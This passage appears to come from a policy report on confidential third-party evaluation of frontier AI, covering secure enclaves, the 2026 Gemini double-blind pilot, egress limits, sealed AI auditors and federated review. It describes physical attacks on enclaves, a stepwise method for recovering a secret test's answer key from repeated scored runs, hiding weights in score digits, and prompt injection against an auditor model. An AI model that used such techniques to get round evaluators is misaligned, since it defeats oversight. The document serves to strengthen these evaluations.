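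The claim that the enclave slows computation by less than 5% comes from a 2023 blog post by NVIDIA, which sells the chip, rather than from a measurement in the pilot. The account of the 2024 trial relied on a similar figure. Other researchers have since found low overheads for models that fit on one GPU, so the figure is plausible for Flash-Lite. It is weak evidence about the slowdown for a model spread over many GPUs. Trask and colleagues warned after the first trial that timing patterns in the traffic between chips could also leak information about such a model.

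Withholding the scores is defensible if the purpose was to test the method. But MLCommons and AVERI could have published the number of prompts and the share of answers that broke the rules without revealing any prompts. They published only a finding that the process works, so customers can't tell from the pilot whether Flash-Lite gives help with explosives.

The pilot succeeded by the partners' own standard. Trask and colleagues write that the framework depends on organisations trusting it enough to put proprietary assets in it, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* names the same goal, which the 2024 trial missed. MLCommons and Singapore took a risk with their reserve prompts. Google risked less, because its weights never left its own cloud. Whether a developer would send its weights to an enclave on someone else's machines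 remains untested.

### Where the pilot departed from the design

The published design for double-blind evaluation is stricter than what the partners managed to run. Trask and colleagues acknowledge three of the four differences in this table. The fourth comes from comparing their diagram of the method with their account of AVERI's test.

| In the design | In the 2026 pilot |
|---|---|
| The evaluator reads the developer's code, and software confirms that any hidden part calls only approved functions | Some of Google's proprietary code was neither open to inspection nor limited to approved functions |
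| Anyone can rebuild the open layers of software and compare the hashes | Google publishes the operating system's source and its expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process, but nobody outside can reproduce a build because it requires private signing keys |
| Each party verifies the signed report itself, with no central service | Google's services sign and verify the report |
| Only overall scores leave the enclave | The model's answers went to AVERI's staff for grading |

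AVERI knew that part of Google's code was uninspected and accepted the set-up, which was reasonable for a trial. But without the allow-list, it had to trust that this code would not copy the prompts somewhere Google could reach.

An outsider who rebuilds the operating system without the signing keys may get a different hash. They cannot tell whether the missing keys or altered code caused the difference, so they cannot conclusively show that the code was substituted. Outside validation of the build process partly makes up for this, provided the validator is competent and the process has not changed since.

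Trask and colleagues also report no comparison between the weights in the enclave and those behind Google's public service.

### One company as developer, cloud operator and verifier

The usual argument for enclaves is that the company running the computer would need the chip maker's help to cheat. In the 2026 pilot, Google ran the computer, supplied the enclave's operating system and verified the report that the enclave was genuine. Google was also the company the evaluators were hiding their prompts from.

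Breaking the guarantee would normally take two dishonest companies, but in the pilot Google alone might have been enough. To read AVERI's prompts, Google could in principle have started an altered system and had its own service report that everything matched, without Intel's involvement. The software also included NVIDIA's attestation tools, which could give AVERI a separate check on the GPU but would not show that the rest of the machine was sound.

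There is no sign that Google did anything of the kind, and risking it for a set of safety prompts would have been strange. The arrangement still protects evaluators from the accidental leaks possible with an ordinary API. Prompts in an enclave are encrypted, so reading them would take a deliberate plan, probably involving several employees, any of whom could report it. The pilot therefore protected evaluators well against accidents but much less well against a company determined to cheat.

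The public announcements do not make this distinction. Isaac and colleagues write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", and recommend the method especially for sensitive tests, such as those on cybersecurity or by government bodies. A company, or a spy inside it, would have the strongest reason to steal the contents of those tests.

Changing the verifier would probably be the easiest improvement. In the 2024 trial, Microsoft and NVIDIA ran the verification services, and neither owned the model or the questions. Trask and colleagues noted then that anyone the parties trusted could run such a service. An evaluator could run its own or ask a national institute to run one. Google would also have to make its operating-system builds reproducible, which could mean separating the signature from the file that outsiders rebuild.

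In their 2026 paper, Trask and colleagues hope eventually to give users something like the browser's lock icon, with the details of hashes and keys hidden. This would address the complaint from the 2024 trial. But the icon would be only as reliable as the service that decides when to show it, and in the 2026 pilot that service belonged to Google. A useful icon would also show who did the checking.

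### Physical attacks on the chips

An operator who controls the building can also attack the hardware. In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on enclaves. Two of them, Battering RAM and WireTap, came out on the same day, according to Slashdot's *Intel and AMD Trusted Enclaves, a Foundation For Network Security, Fall* (2025). Battering RAM defeated both Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP and let an attacker read and alter protected data. WireTap let an attacker read data protected by SGX without leaving a trace. The trade publication SecurityWeek reported that both worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

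The third attack, *TEE.fail*, was developed by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix and works on servers with the newer DDR5 memory. The Hacker News' *New TEE.Fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025) reported that the team extracted cryptographic keys from Intel's TDX and the latest version of AMD's SEV-SNP, including, in some cases, attestation keys from fully updated machines. The team also used extracted keys to defeat NVIDIA's GPU protection, which relies on the main processor's attestation of the machine. An attacker could run an AI workload unprotected while the customer's checks showed that protection was on.

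The 2026 pilot depended on Intel's TDX and an NVIDIA GPU, a combination that the TEE.fail attack undermined. Researchers had published the attack ten months before Google announced the pilot, but Trask and colleagues do not discuss it in their paper. They write that the root of trust fails if a chip's secrets leak, but do not mention that researchers had already extracted attestation keys.

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* describes a three-minute attack that requires physical access to the server and control of the core of its operating system. The equipment costs under $1,000, while earlier research put a comparable set-up at around $170,000. An outside hacker would find the necessary access hard to get, but a cloud company and some of its staff already have it.

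Anyone who holds a stolen attestation key may also be able to make a different, unprotected computer pass as a secure one, so the computer running the test need not show any signs of tampering. An evaluator could reduce this risk by accepting attestation reports only from machines that an inspector has examined and sealed.

Intel and AMD both published advisories on TEE.fail. According to SC Media, they consider physical attacks outside what their products are meant to withstand, and neither plans a fix. Most customers can tolerate this because their typical threat is a hacker or another tenant on the same machine, and data centres have guards. But an evaluator testing a company's model in that company's own data centre needs to keep information secret from the company, which has physical access to the machines.

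### Flaws in the software

Other flaws could be exploited without breaking into the hardware. The personal blog Unmitigated Risk lists enclave weaknesses alongside the launches of commercial AI services that rely on them. In 2023, CacheWarp became the first software-based attack to break SEV-SNP's guarantee that nobody has tampered with the protected data. The following year, two attacks affected Intel's TDX, and one called HyperTheft recovered the weights of AI models from enclaves, which gives developers reason to worry too.

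In February 2025, Google found that AMD's check on updates to its processors' internal code was too weak, so malicious code could load on a machine with SEV-SNP. Trask and colleagues trust the closed layers of the system because the operator can't alter them to attack one customer, but this flaw would have allowed that. An evaluator can refuse a version once its flaws are known, but that gives no protection before somebody finds them.

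The software that a company builds around the chip can also fail, even when the chip works correctly. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a review by the security firm Trail of Bits of the enclave system that WhatsApp, owned by Meta, uses to run AI on users' data. The firm found 28 issues, eight of which could have let an attacker bypass the privacy protections. In one, the system loaded settings after the chip had measured the software, so a malicious insider at Meta could have used them to make the enclave run hostile code without changing the measurement that customers checked. Trail of Bits describes how the notable problems were fixed.

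PySyft, the software that handles approvals in a double-blind evaluation, has a harder job than WhatsApp's system because it holds the secrets of two parties who distrust each other and runs code from both. OpenMined says scrutiny by AVERI and Singapore's institute made PySyft stronger. Neither OpenMined nor Trask and colleagues report an independent security audit of it. For a future evaluation with government prompts, such an audit would be more useful than another demonstration.

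### Who should hold the machine

Moving the enclave to a cloud that the developer does not own would remove the overlap in Google's roles, but it would only change who poses the physical risk, because whoever runs the data centre has the access that TEE.fail requires. If the developer runs it, the prompts are exposed. If the evaluator runs it, the weights are exposed, and if a third company runs it, both are exposed to that company.

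A developer has more to lose from a leak than an evaluator does. Leaked weights cannot be recovered, while an evaluator can replace leaked prompts, though this may take months of expert work and leaked weapons prompts could themselves do harm. Developers will therefore push to host the test themselves, and they have the stronger bargaining position because nobody can run the test without their model.

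Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave services, describes a similar arrangement as a "verifiable clean room", in which the auditor brings the test, the lab brings its weights, and the auditor leaves with only the agreed results. Such a firm could serve as a neutral host, although it would have an interest in calling the technology safe. Another candidate is the secure-review host in the Oxford proposal. Staff from both sides could inspect the server, seal it and watch the room during the run. This loses some of the convenience of enclaves, but it addresses the physical attacks that Intel and AMD have said they will not fix.

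### Proofs that do not depend on a chip

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid the need to trust a cloud company or a chip maker. In 2024, Tobin South and colleagues proposed using such proofs for evaluations, in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. The developer first publishes a *commitment* to the weights, a short value that reveals nothing about them but that fits no other weights the developer could find. In outline, with w the weights, r a random number that hides them, f the model, xᵢ the questions and aᵢ the reference answers:

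> c = Commit( w, r )
>
> yᵢ = f( w, xᵢ ), for i = 1 to n
>
> S = (1/n) × Σ score( yᵢ, aᵢ )

The developer then produces a proof that it knows some w and r for which all three lines hold. Anyone can check the proof against c, the questions, the reference answers and the score S without learning the weights. The developer could later attach a similar proof to an answer it gives a customer to show that the answer came from the tested model. Physical access to a server would not help a developer cheat. It would have to break the cryptography or exploit a bug in the proof software.

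The obstacle is computing time. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM*, also from 2024, that they could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes per prompt, the invented 2,400-prompt test of Frontier-7B would take 25 days on one such machine. Trask and colleagues put leading models in the trillions of parameters. If proving time grew in proportion to size, a proof for a one-trillion-parameter model would take about 19 hours, and the full test would take more than five years of machine time. Proof systems have probably become faster since 2024, and a developer could split the work across many machines, so these figures are only a rough guide to how long the test would take now. Proof systems also work with whole numbers, so the developer usually has to prove a rounded version of the model, which may not behave like the original.

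An enclave can keep an evaluator's questions secret from the developer, which a proof could not do even if it took no computation to produce. The developer has to run the model to build the proof and therefore sees the questions. South and colleagues designed their method for public questions and private weights. An evaluator could keep a test secret until the developer has published its commitment, then hand over the questions and demand a proof. The developer could not have trained that version on them, because the changed weights would no longer match the commitment. But the evaluator could use the questions only once, and the developer would then have any dangerous material they contained. For prompts that have to stay secret or be reused, an enclave is more practical, though it depends on whoever controls the machine.

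## Controlling what leaves a confidential review

Enclaves and secure rooms hide the material that goes into a review, but the findings have to come out, and every useful finding discloses something. If a secret model gives dangerous answers to 72 of 2,400 secret prompts, an evaluator who sees that figure learns something about the model, and a developer who sees it learns something about the test. A review therefore needs rules for *egress*, which is everything the parties let out of an enclave or review room, as well as for inputs.

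The hardware does not supply those rules. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, confidential computing does not stop an application from logging the data it handles. It also does not protect against vulnerable code inside the enclave or side channels, which are indirect leaks through effects such as timing.

*Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026) proposes treating every release of sensitive model information as a separate decision that depends on what is leaving, where it is going and how much has already left. The draft is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, and has no official standing. It is still useful here because it separates permission to compute something inside an enclave from permission to release it, and a program may need to compute something that nobody should take out.

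### Looking inside a model without taking it away

Egress rules are hardest to write when evaluators want to see a model's internal workings. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argued that evaluators need this access to uncover latent risks. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for ICML 2026, gives examples of what black-box tests can miss, such as abilities a model suppresses, covert mechanisms, and dangerous knowledge a developer has only partly removed.

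The ICML paper proposes a "de facto glass-box" architecture, in which evaluators study a model's internal computations without receiving its weights. The model runs in an enclave, and evaluators request internal signals through a standard *instrumentation interface*. A governed export step limits how much they can extract. The paper also describes three deployment layouts that distribute trust differently, so a developer who rejects one might accept another. The layout matters because whoever controls the building can attack the hardware.

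McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe a closely related design by Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels. Its interface offers four kinds of access:

- *Activation capture* copies the numbers that the model's layers produce as it processes text.
- *Representation steering* changes those numbers during a run to see how the model's behaviour changes.
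- *Expert-routing analysis* shows which of the model's specialised sub-networks handle each piece of text.
- *Input gradients* measure how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly.

The boundary between a signal and a weight is less clear than this list suggests. Consider the simplest possible model, which multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results:

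> y = w · x, so the gradient of y with respect to x is w

For a linear model with a single output, the gradient of the output with respect to the input is the weight vector, so an evaluator who requested one input gradient would receive all of the weights. Recovering the weights of a large language model would be far harder because each gradient mixes the effects of many layers. But an interface can leak parameters without exporting a weights file, so the export step has to limit how many signals leave and how precise they are.

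Pour Demain has tested part of the design. It ran vLLM-Lens, an open-source tool from UK AISI for reading and steering a model's activations, on GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, inside an enclave with eight GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil supplied the enclave software, report that the enclave slowed the work by 33% to 38%. Enclaves slow ordinary text generation by only about 5% to 7%.

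Most of the difference comes from how the tool works. Normally the software records the GPU instructions needed to produce a token, then replays them with one command. A replay skips the extra code that copies out activations, so the tool turns recording off. The processor then sends every instruction separately across the encrypted link to the GPU.

The 33% to 38% figure also leaves out the slowdown from turning recording off, because it compares the slow mode inside the enclave with the slow mode outside it. In McCann-Sayles and Verma's timings, ordinary generation without the enclave took 0.445 seconds, while generation with both the tool and the enclave took 2.168 seconds, almost five times as long. The tool's slow mode took 1.567 seconds without the enclave, so the enclave adds less of the delay than the slow mode does. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning recording off only for the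 layers under study, which nobody had done when they wrote.

This test measured speed, so it could not show whether an evaluator could reconstruct something valuable from the exported signals. The ICML paper considers the underlying enclave technology ready for production but says the instrumentation layer still "requires implementation and empirical validation". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise notes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what organisations have implemented.

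OpenMined is more optimistic, writing in its announcement of a November 2026 event about this research that the obstacle to deep audits "is no longer physics or economics" but institutional design. The speed results support the claim about economics for a model that fits on eight GPUs. Trask and colleagues still list large clusters and software that hides a model's architecture as future work. Alejandro Tlaie, who did the research at Pour Demain, moved to OpenMined in September. A European pilot involving an evaluator, a governance partner and a leading AI company will be proposed at the event, but as of early October 2026 it is only a proposal.

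### How long a capped channel would take to leak a model

The simplest export rule is a cap on the amount of data that can leave each day. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, and the cap is 100 megabytes (MB) a day:

> Size of the weights = 10¹² bytes = 1 terabyte (TB)
>
> Time to leak them = 10¹² ÷ 10⁸ = 10,000 days, or about 27 years

Even if an intruder controlled the evaluator's software and used the whole allowance to copy weights, the model would be obsolete long before the copy finished. Compressing each parameter to half a byte would cut the time to about 14 years. A cap on volume therefore protects strongly against theft of the whole model, even if nobody can tell what the outgoing files contain.

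Whether the cap allows a proper review depends on what the evaluator needs to take out. The next table assumes that the trillion-parameter model is tested with 2,400 prompts, as in the invented Frontier-7B test, and that each answer has 300 tokens, with four bytes of text per token. It also assumes that the model has 100 layers, each producing 8,000 two-byte numbers for every token.

| What leaves the enclave | Approximate size | What the evaluator can do with it |
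|---|---|---|
| Whether the model passed | 1 bit | Report the verdict |
| The number of dangerous answers | 12 bits | Compare the count with the threshold |
| A mark for each answer | 300 bytes | Find the prompts that caused trouble |
| The text of every answer | 3 MB | Grade the answers again by hand |
| All the activations | 1.2 TB | Carry out new analyses of the model's internals |

The activations would take up more space than the weights, and exporting them under the cap of 100 MB a day would take more than 31 years. An evaluator who wants to study activations therefore has to analyse them inside the enclave and export a summary, such as one score per prompt. The other results would fit under the cap many times over. For an evaluator who only wants the answers, the daily cap is more than 30 times what the whole test requires, and a cap of 3 MB for the entire review would be safer.

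### Why counting bytes is not enough

A small output can reveal more than a large one. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that even the size of a model's weights or serving code can be highly sensitive. An evaluator who could ask yes-or-no questions such as "does the model have more than 500 billion parameters?" could halve the range with each answer. Forty answers, or five bytes, would be enough to find the exact count for any model with up to about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) parameters. A single exported set of activations also reveals the number of layers it covers and the width of each, because anyone can count the numbers in the file.

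A cap that protects the weights for decades can still let out enough text for a competitor to train its own model on, a process called distillation. At four bytes per token, 100 MB a day is 25 million tokens, or 750 million in a month. Das warns that thousands or millions of observations can add up to a valuable training set even when each reveals little. But the proposed controls do not apply to ordinary answers that the recipient is entitled to collect, so limiting distillation by an evaluator would require a tighter cap on text or a contract that forbids distillation.

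Leaks can also expose the test to the developer. Suppose a secret test has 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and the developer may run it as often as it likes but sees only the total score.

1. The developer submits a dummy model that always answers A and notes the score.
2. It changes the first answer to B. If the score falls, A was correct. If the score rises, B was correct.
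3. If the score stays the same, the developer tries C, which shows whether the answer is C or D.
4. It repeats these steps for the other 99 questions.

After about 200 runs, the developer has the whole answer key without having seen a question and can build a model that scores 100%. In a double-blind evaluation, the evaluator approves each run, so it could refuse further runs long before then. The export rule should therefore limit the number of runs as well as the size of each result.

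A dishonest evaluator could also write evaluation code that hides pieces of the model's weights in the last digits of a score. A standard 64-bit number has room for this, but a score rounded to a whole percentage has only 101 possible values and so carries less than seven bits. Fixed formats and rounding are easy precautions, and most readers of a safety report don't need the extra digits.

The limits also have to survive resets and cover every way out of the machine. Das points out that an attacker could restore an earlier snapshot of the virtual machine, which would reset a software counter and let them use the same allowance again. Information could also bypass the counter through debugging tools, telemetry, shared storage or the links between GPUs. Das proposes keeping the running total in protected storage that nobody can roll back, and making every route out depend on the same check.

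Exploratory work makes this harder, because the parties cannot approve a reviewer's commands before the reviewer knows which ones are necessary. METR and Redwood's investigators, for example, needed return visits to OpenAI because their early drafts raised new questions. *INTCC* (2026) describes the same difficulty in ordinary confidential computing, where debugging a protected program risks exposing data to the people the enclave is meant to exclude. Its solution attaches rules to the data, so a user can choose commands during a session, but only data that meets an agreed declassification policy can leave the enclave. Someone still has to write that policy, and there is no established list of which internal facts about AI models are harmless to release.

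### Querying training data that the evaluator cannot see

An evaluator may also need to check a developer's training data, for example to find out whether it includes text about dangerous pathogens. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, and OpenMined demonstrated a way to do this without the developer handing over the data. EleutherAI acted as the developer and hosted a non-public dataset of more than 200,000 documents. These included ordinary web text and a dataset from the UK's AI Safety Institute with many references to three relatively benign biological agents, which stood in for dangerous ones.

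The evaluator never had direct access to the documents. It wrote a search program, tested it on mock data and submitted it to EleutherAI, which could approve it or ask for changes. PySyft ran the approved code on the real data. EleutherAI inspected the results and released only a summary to the evaluator.

The search used TF-IDF, a standard method that ranks documents by how often they contain a term, adjusted for how common the term is elsewhere. It flagged roughly 60 documents. EleutherAI knew which documents were relevant, so it could measure *precision* (the share of flagged documents that were relevant) and *recall* (the share of relevant documents that the search flagged).

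| Search term | Documents returned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" (a soil bacterium) | 0.01% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| "RSV" (a respiratory virus) | 0.03% | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| "influenza" | 0.03% | 0.21 | 0.57 |

EleutherAI wanted to know whether the data contained each agent, and the search was good enough for that because there were several relevant documents to find. A "no" would be much weaker evidence than a "yes". With recall of 0.57, a search for a single relevant influenza document would miss it about 43% of the time, assuming it resembled the others. EleutherAI notes that large models can learn from even a few related documents, so these misses matter. In a real review nobody would have a list of the relevant documents, so the recall would be unknown. EleutherAI therefore advises evaluators to measure how well their search works before they run it remotely.

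The arrangement protected the developer more than the evaluator. EleutherAI read the search code, as any developer would, and a list of search terms for real weapons could itself be sensitive. The evaluator had no proof that the approved code had run on the promised data, which EleutherAI lists as a problem for future work. Enclaves that hash each record as they read it, such as those in PAL\*M, could prove that the code ran on a particular dataset, but the evaluator would still need evidence that the developer had trained its model on that dataset.

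### Human checks on outputs

Research on confidential records routinely includes an inspection similar to EleutherAI's. On OpenSAFELY, a platform for studying patient records in England's National Health Service, researchers write their code against dummy data, the platform runs it on the real records, and trained checkers review the results before release. The checkers look for results that could identify a patient, such as a count based on only a few people.

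Checkers also have to consider results together. If one table shows 50 patients with a disease in a town and another shows 49 after leaving out everyone over 90, together they reveal that exactly one person over 90 has it, though each looks harmless alone. Searches of training data have the same weakness. An evaluator who asks how many documents contain a phrase, first in the whole dataset and then in everything except one source, can subtract the answers and learn whether the developer used that source. A checker who sees only the latest request would miss this, so checkers need a record of everything already released.

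The checker's job is harder in an AI review than in health research for two reasons. First, health researchers have a fairly clear idea of what a harmful disclosure looks like, because the aim is to prevent anyone from identifying a patient. There is no equivalent rule of thumb for trade secrets, and a checker may not recognise that a particular number reveals how a competitor's model works. Second, a developer that checks results about its own model has a reason to hide unfavourable ones, whereas OpenSAFELY's checkers have no reason to hide a finding that a drug works badly.

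The developer knows best which details are secret, so it should probably be able to flag them. Staff at a secure-review host could then decide what to remove and record what they removed and why. SecureBio's rule against removing results to hide poor performance would work well here, because the staff applying it would have no product to protect.

### An AI reviewer sealed in an enclave

A human checker has to read the secrets, may remember them, and cannot work through millions of transcripts. *Auditor in a box*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes replacing the human with an open-weight language model inside an enclave. Both sides send their secrets to the model, which returns only an agreed verdict.

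The two sides first sign a *plan* that specifies the inputs, every prompt and piece of code, and the permitted outputs. Once they have checked the enclave and sent in their data, the model carries out the plan and a simple program checks the output. That program can limit each release to one bit, whatever the model does. At one run a week, at most 52 bits would leave in a year. The 100 MB cap, by comparison, allows up to 800 million bits a day.

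In the prototype's example, a user uploads their chat messages and an AI company may ask what share are about work. The enclave checks that the question is within the agreed scope, classifies the messages and releases only the totals, after applying a minimum group size of three. The software runs, but its creators say it does not yet secure users' data. Anyone can sign in as both the user and the company, and no one with a real motive to break the system has tried to.

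The similar system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) adds signed records of the model's weights, the inputs and the policy on information flow, so that a regulator could confirm that these produced a given output. The auditor in *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) still uses models from outside AI services, so the parties have to trust another company. The paper predicts that AI providers will soon offer versions of their models that run inside enclaves.

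*Auditor in a box* depends mainly on a secure enclave and a suitable language model. The enclave's security is doubtful when one party has physical access to the machine. The model must be capable enough to judge accurately and open enough for both sides to examine, and even a capable model can fail if it lacks the context to answer the question. The design also assumes that neither side wants to be caught cheating, so it suits companies with reputations to protect better than hostile states.

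The post raises three problems that would remain even if the enclave were perfect.

*Agreeing on the plan.* A prompt is much less precise than a program, and two people can read the same instruction differently. Each side needs to know how the model will apply the prompt to data they cannot see. The post compares agreeing on a plan to negotiating a contract and suggests better tools for testing a draft plan on examples.

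*Handling wrong verdicts.* If the model wrongly flags a company, the company should be able to produce evidence that clears it. It can either correct the data that caused the mistake or ask a second question whose answer explains the mistake, and the enclave checks both under signed prompts. A public ledger records every appeal, so repeated attempts to find a passing version are visible. The post concludes that the model can therefore be more sensitive, even if it raises more false alarms. Appeals work less well for violations the model misses, because only the company could point out the error, and the company benefits from it.

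*Resisting strange or hostile inputs.* A company could hide instructions to the model in its own data (prompt injection). Because the model is open, the company can practise on an identical copy until the attack works. The post suggests choosing at random among several models and letting each side install a secret filter in front of the model to detect the other's attacks. The filters would be read-only, and their output would also need a strict limit to keep them from leaking data.

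A sealed reviewer's mistakes are also hard to correct from the outside. Wijk and colleagues caught the mistakes of the AI agents that read OpenAI's transcripts because they could read the transcripts too. A person who receives only one bit from an enclave cannot do that. Similarly, a panel could find the 8% judge error in the Frontier-7B example by regrading answers, but could not detect it from a verdict of "below the threshold" alone.

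The post's proposal for recurring audits would reduce this problem. An evaluator with broad access inside a company would work out which questions matter, such as whether the company trains on a model's chain of thought, and turn each into an automatic check that reports one bit a week. The evaluator would return periodically to confirm that the checks still cover the company's real systems, because an enclave can show that an agreed process ran but not that the company did nothing else outside it.

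In 2025, Anthropic gave METR a mistaken first answer about training pressure on its model's chain of thought, and the mistake came to light when METR asked for details. An automatic check that read the training records and returned only "yes" or "no" might have caught the mistake sooner. But if the check had read the wrong records and returned "no", METR would have had no details to question. One-bit checks are therefore best for questions that evaluators have already investigated in person, where they know which records to read and how often the check is wrong.

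## Sharing the reviewing among several institutions

An expert in weapons biology may know little about hacking agents, and few institutions employ specialists in both. Two ways of dividing the work among institutions are both called "federated". In *federated evaluation*, each institution keeps its own test data and receives the model for testing. In *federated review*, several independent hosts examine confidential evidence under common rules and report whether it supports a claim. Hospitals have used federated evaluation since at least 2022, but federated review of AI safety claims is still a proposal.

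### Testing one model at many hospitals

The best-documented example of federated evaluation is MedPerf, an open-source platform for medical AI run by MLCommons. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, explain why hospitals need it. A model that reads scans well at one hospital may fail at another, so developers need to test it on many groups of patients. But a hospital that shares records risks theft, lawsuits and breaches of privacy law, and the agreement to transfer the data often takes several months or more. MedPerf avoids the transfer by sending the models to the hospitals:

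1. A benchmark committee, which might include clinicians, regulators and patient groups, chooses a medical task. It supplies three software containers, which are packages that run the same way on different computers. One prepares the data, one holds an example model and one calculates the scores. A MedPerf administrator approves the benchmark.
2. Each hospital runs the preparation container on its own records. The container converts them to a common format and checks for corrupted data. It also computes summary statistics, which the hospital can choose to share.
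3. Each developer puts its model in a container. MedPerf checks that the model is compatible with the benchmark, and the committee decides whether to admit it.
4. Each hospital downloads the admitted models, verifies the files and runs them on its own data. The scoring container compares the models' answers with the correct ones. The run needs no network connection, which makes it easier to establish exactly what came out of it.
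5. Hospital staff look at the scores and decide whether to upload them. The platform combines the results and shares them under the committee's policy.

MedPerf's central server stores no patient data and no models. Evaluation scores reveal far less about patients than the updates that hospitals exchange when they train a model together.

The largest test in the 2023 paper was the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, in which models had to outline brain tumours on scans. MedPerf ran 41 models at 32 sites on six continents. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reported the results and found that the models' worst performances exposed failures specific to particular data. The 2023 paper's four other pilots were smaller, and two of them used public data sets, each standing in for a hospital. Participants in the challenge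 and the pilots complained of thin documentation and poor error messages. Benchmark administrators had so little information about the data sets that they had to check by hand whether each one suited a model.

In a later study, researchers trained a model on 10,208 brain scans from 53 sites and tested it on 1,568 scans at seven sites in North America and Europe. According to MLCommons, each site prepared its data and ran the test locally through a web interface, and the lead investigator followed the results on a dashboard. He said the sites had worked without significant delays for technical support.

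### Hiding the model from the hospital

The original version of MedPerf protected patients better than it protected developers, because each hospital downloaded the models. Karargyris and colleagues left protecting the models to later versions. In August 2026 Google Cloud and MLCommons announced a version that runs in secure enclaves, on the same combination of Intel TDX and NVIDIA H100 hardware as the Gemini pilot. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* that the hospitals, the other participants and Google cannot see the patient data or the model code during the test.

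This changes what "federated" means in practice, because the scans have to be sent, in encrypted form, to Google's machines, where the enclaves run. A hospital therefore gives up some physical control over its data so that the developer can keep its model secret. Google has less of a conflict of interest here than in the Gemini pilot, at least when the model under test is not its own, because it has no obvious reason to steal a benchmark to make its product look better. The physical attacks on enclaves still apply.

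Mitchell also reports that one model in the brain-tumour work reached 95% accuracy at one institution and only 63% at another. If the two had contributed equal numbers of scans, the average would have been 79%, which is far from either result. A federated test should therefore release a score for each site, even though this reveals slightly more information.

Safety testers could use the same approach for languages, since a model might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Malay. Institutes in several countries could each keep a private set of prompts in their own languages and test the same model with them. Singapore's part in the Gemini pilot, which used prompts written for its own context, was a small step in this direction.

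MedPerf would need two changes for this purpose. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) notes that each benchmark supplies its own software for preparing data, so MedPerf cannot fully translate between institutions' formats. That matters less for text prompts than for medical records, but institutions would still have to agree on what counts as a harmful answer. MedPerf also lets developers choose, if the committee allows it, whether to share their models' results with others. A safety network should not offer that option, because the developers with the worst scores would be the most likely to withhold them.

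### Assigning claims to hosts

Federated evaluation produces scores, but someone still has to judge whether the scores support a safety claim. For claims whose evidence must stay confidential, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a "federated colloquium" of secure-review hosts. Their candidate hosts are the national AI institutes of the UK, the US and Japan, similar bodies emerging in the EU and India, METR, the Center for AI Safety (a US non-profit) and university laboratories with secure facilities.

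The conference's senior organisers would keep a register of each host's expertise and assign each claim by its most sensitive subject:

| Subject | Host that the proposal suggests |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A national institute equipped for chemistry and biology |
| Autonomous cyber-attack | METR or a similar specialist |
| Modelling of systemic risk | A university partner with the right facilities |
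| Deception | None named |
| Self-replication | None named |

The blank entries matter because few organisations test for deception. Apollo Research, which does, is not among the named candidates.

If no host clearly fits, two hosts review the claim together and one leads. Authors can petition for a different host within seven days of learning who theirs is. They can cite a conflict of interest, past adversarial dealings with the host, or a practical obstacle such as a legal bar on sending data to the host's country. The organisers rule on the petition.

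The host's reviewers then examine the evidence under the host's own procedures and write the adequacy statement. A central panel at the conference checks every statement against the tier rules before publication. It also audits a sample of statements from each cycle and publishes figures on how consistent the hosts are. But elsewhere in the proposal, the central panel reads the evidence and writes the statement itself. Vishwarupe and colleagues do not reconcile the two accounts, and their estimate of 40 to 60 hours per paper assumes that one panel does the reviewing. If a host's team and the central panel both had to read the evidence, each paper would take many more hours.

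### What several hosts would gain

Vishwarupe and colleagues claim four advantages over a single host. Several hosts can review more claims at once (*parallel capacity*), and specialists review specialised claims (*domain matching*). The system does not depend on one institute's budget, legal status or government (*political robustness*). Institutions that already handle secrets do the sensitive part, so the conference coordinates the work without becoming a regulator, which they call *institutional humility*.

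Domain matching is the most convincing of the four. Capacity hardly matters while the pilot is capped at five papers a cycle, and later, adding hosts will increase it only if they have different reviewers.

Political robustness can also conflict with domain matching. Suppose each host has an independent 10% chance of withdrawing or changing its remit within three years. If a single host covers all five subjects, there is a 10% chance of losing all of them. If five specialist hosts each cover one subject, the chance of losing all five is almost zero, but the chance of losing at least one is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). Having two hosts for each subject would reduce that to about 5%. The proposal does not require a backup host for any subject.

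Events in the US show that the political risk is real. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had its mandate "refocused on national security" in 2025. Its work now includes looking for security flaws and malign foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems. (Google supported the project, and the British defence think tank RUSI published the paper.) The center could probably review a claim about weapons or hacking at least as well as before, but it is less clear whether it would give the same priority to a claim about deception. A Chinese developer would also have good reason to object to giving its evidence to a center with this mandate.

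The UK's institute had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025. New names are weak evidence of new priorities, but the two changes came close together, so it may be too optimistic to assume that hosts change independently. Because governments influence one another, a shift in one government's priorities can spread to several hosts at once. Adding independent non-profits and universities would therefore make the arrangement more robust than adding another national institute.

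### Three ways it could fail

The proposal acknowledges three new risks. Hosts could apply different standards, authors could seek out the most lenient host, and the colloquium could shrink until only one host remained.

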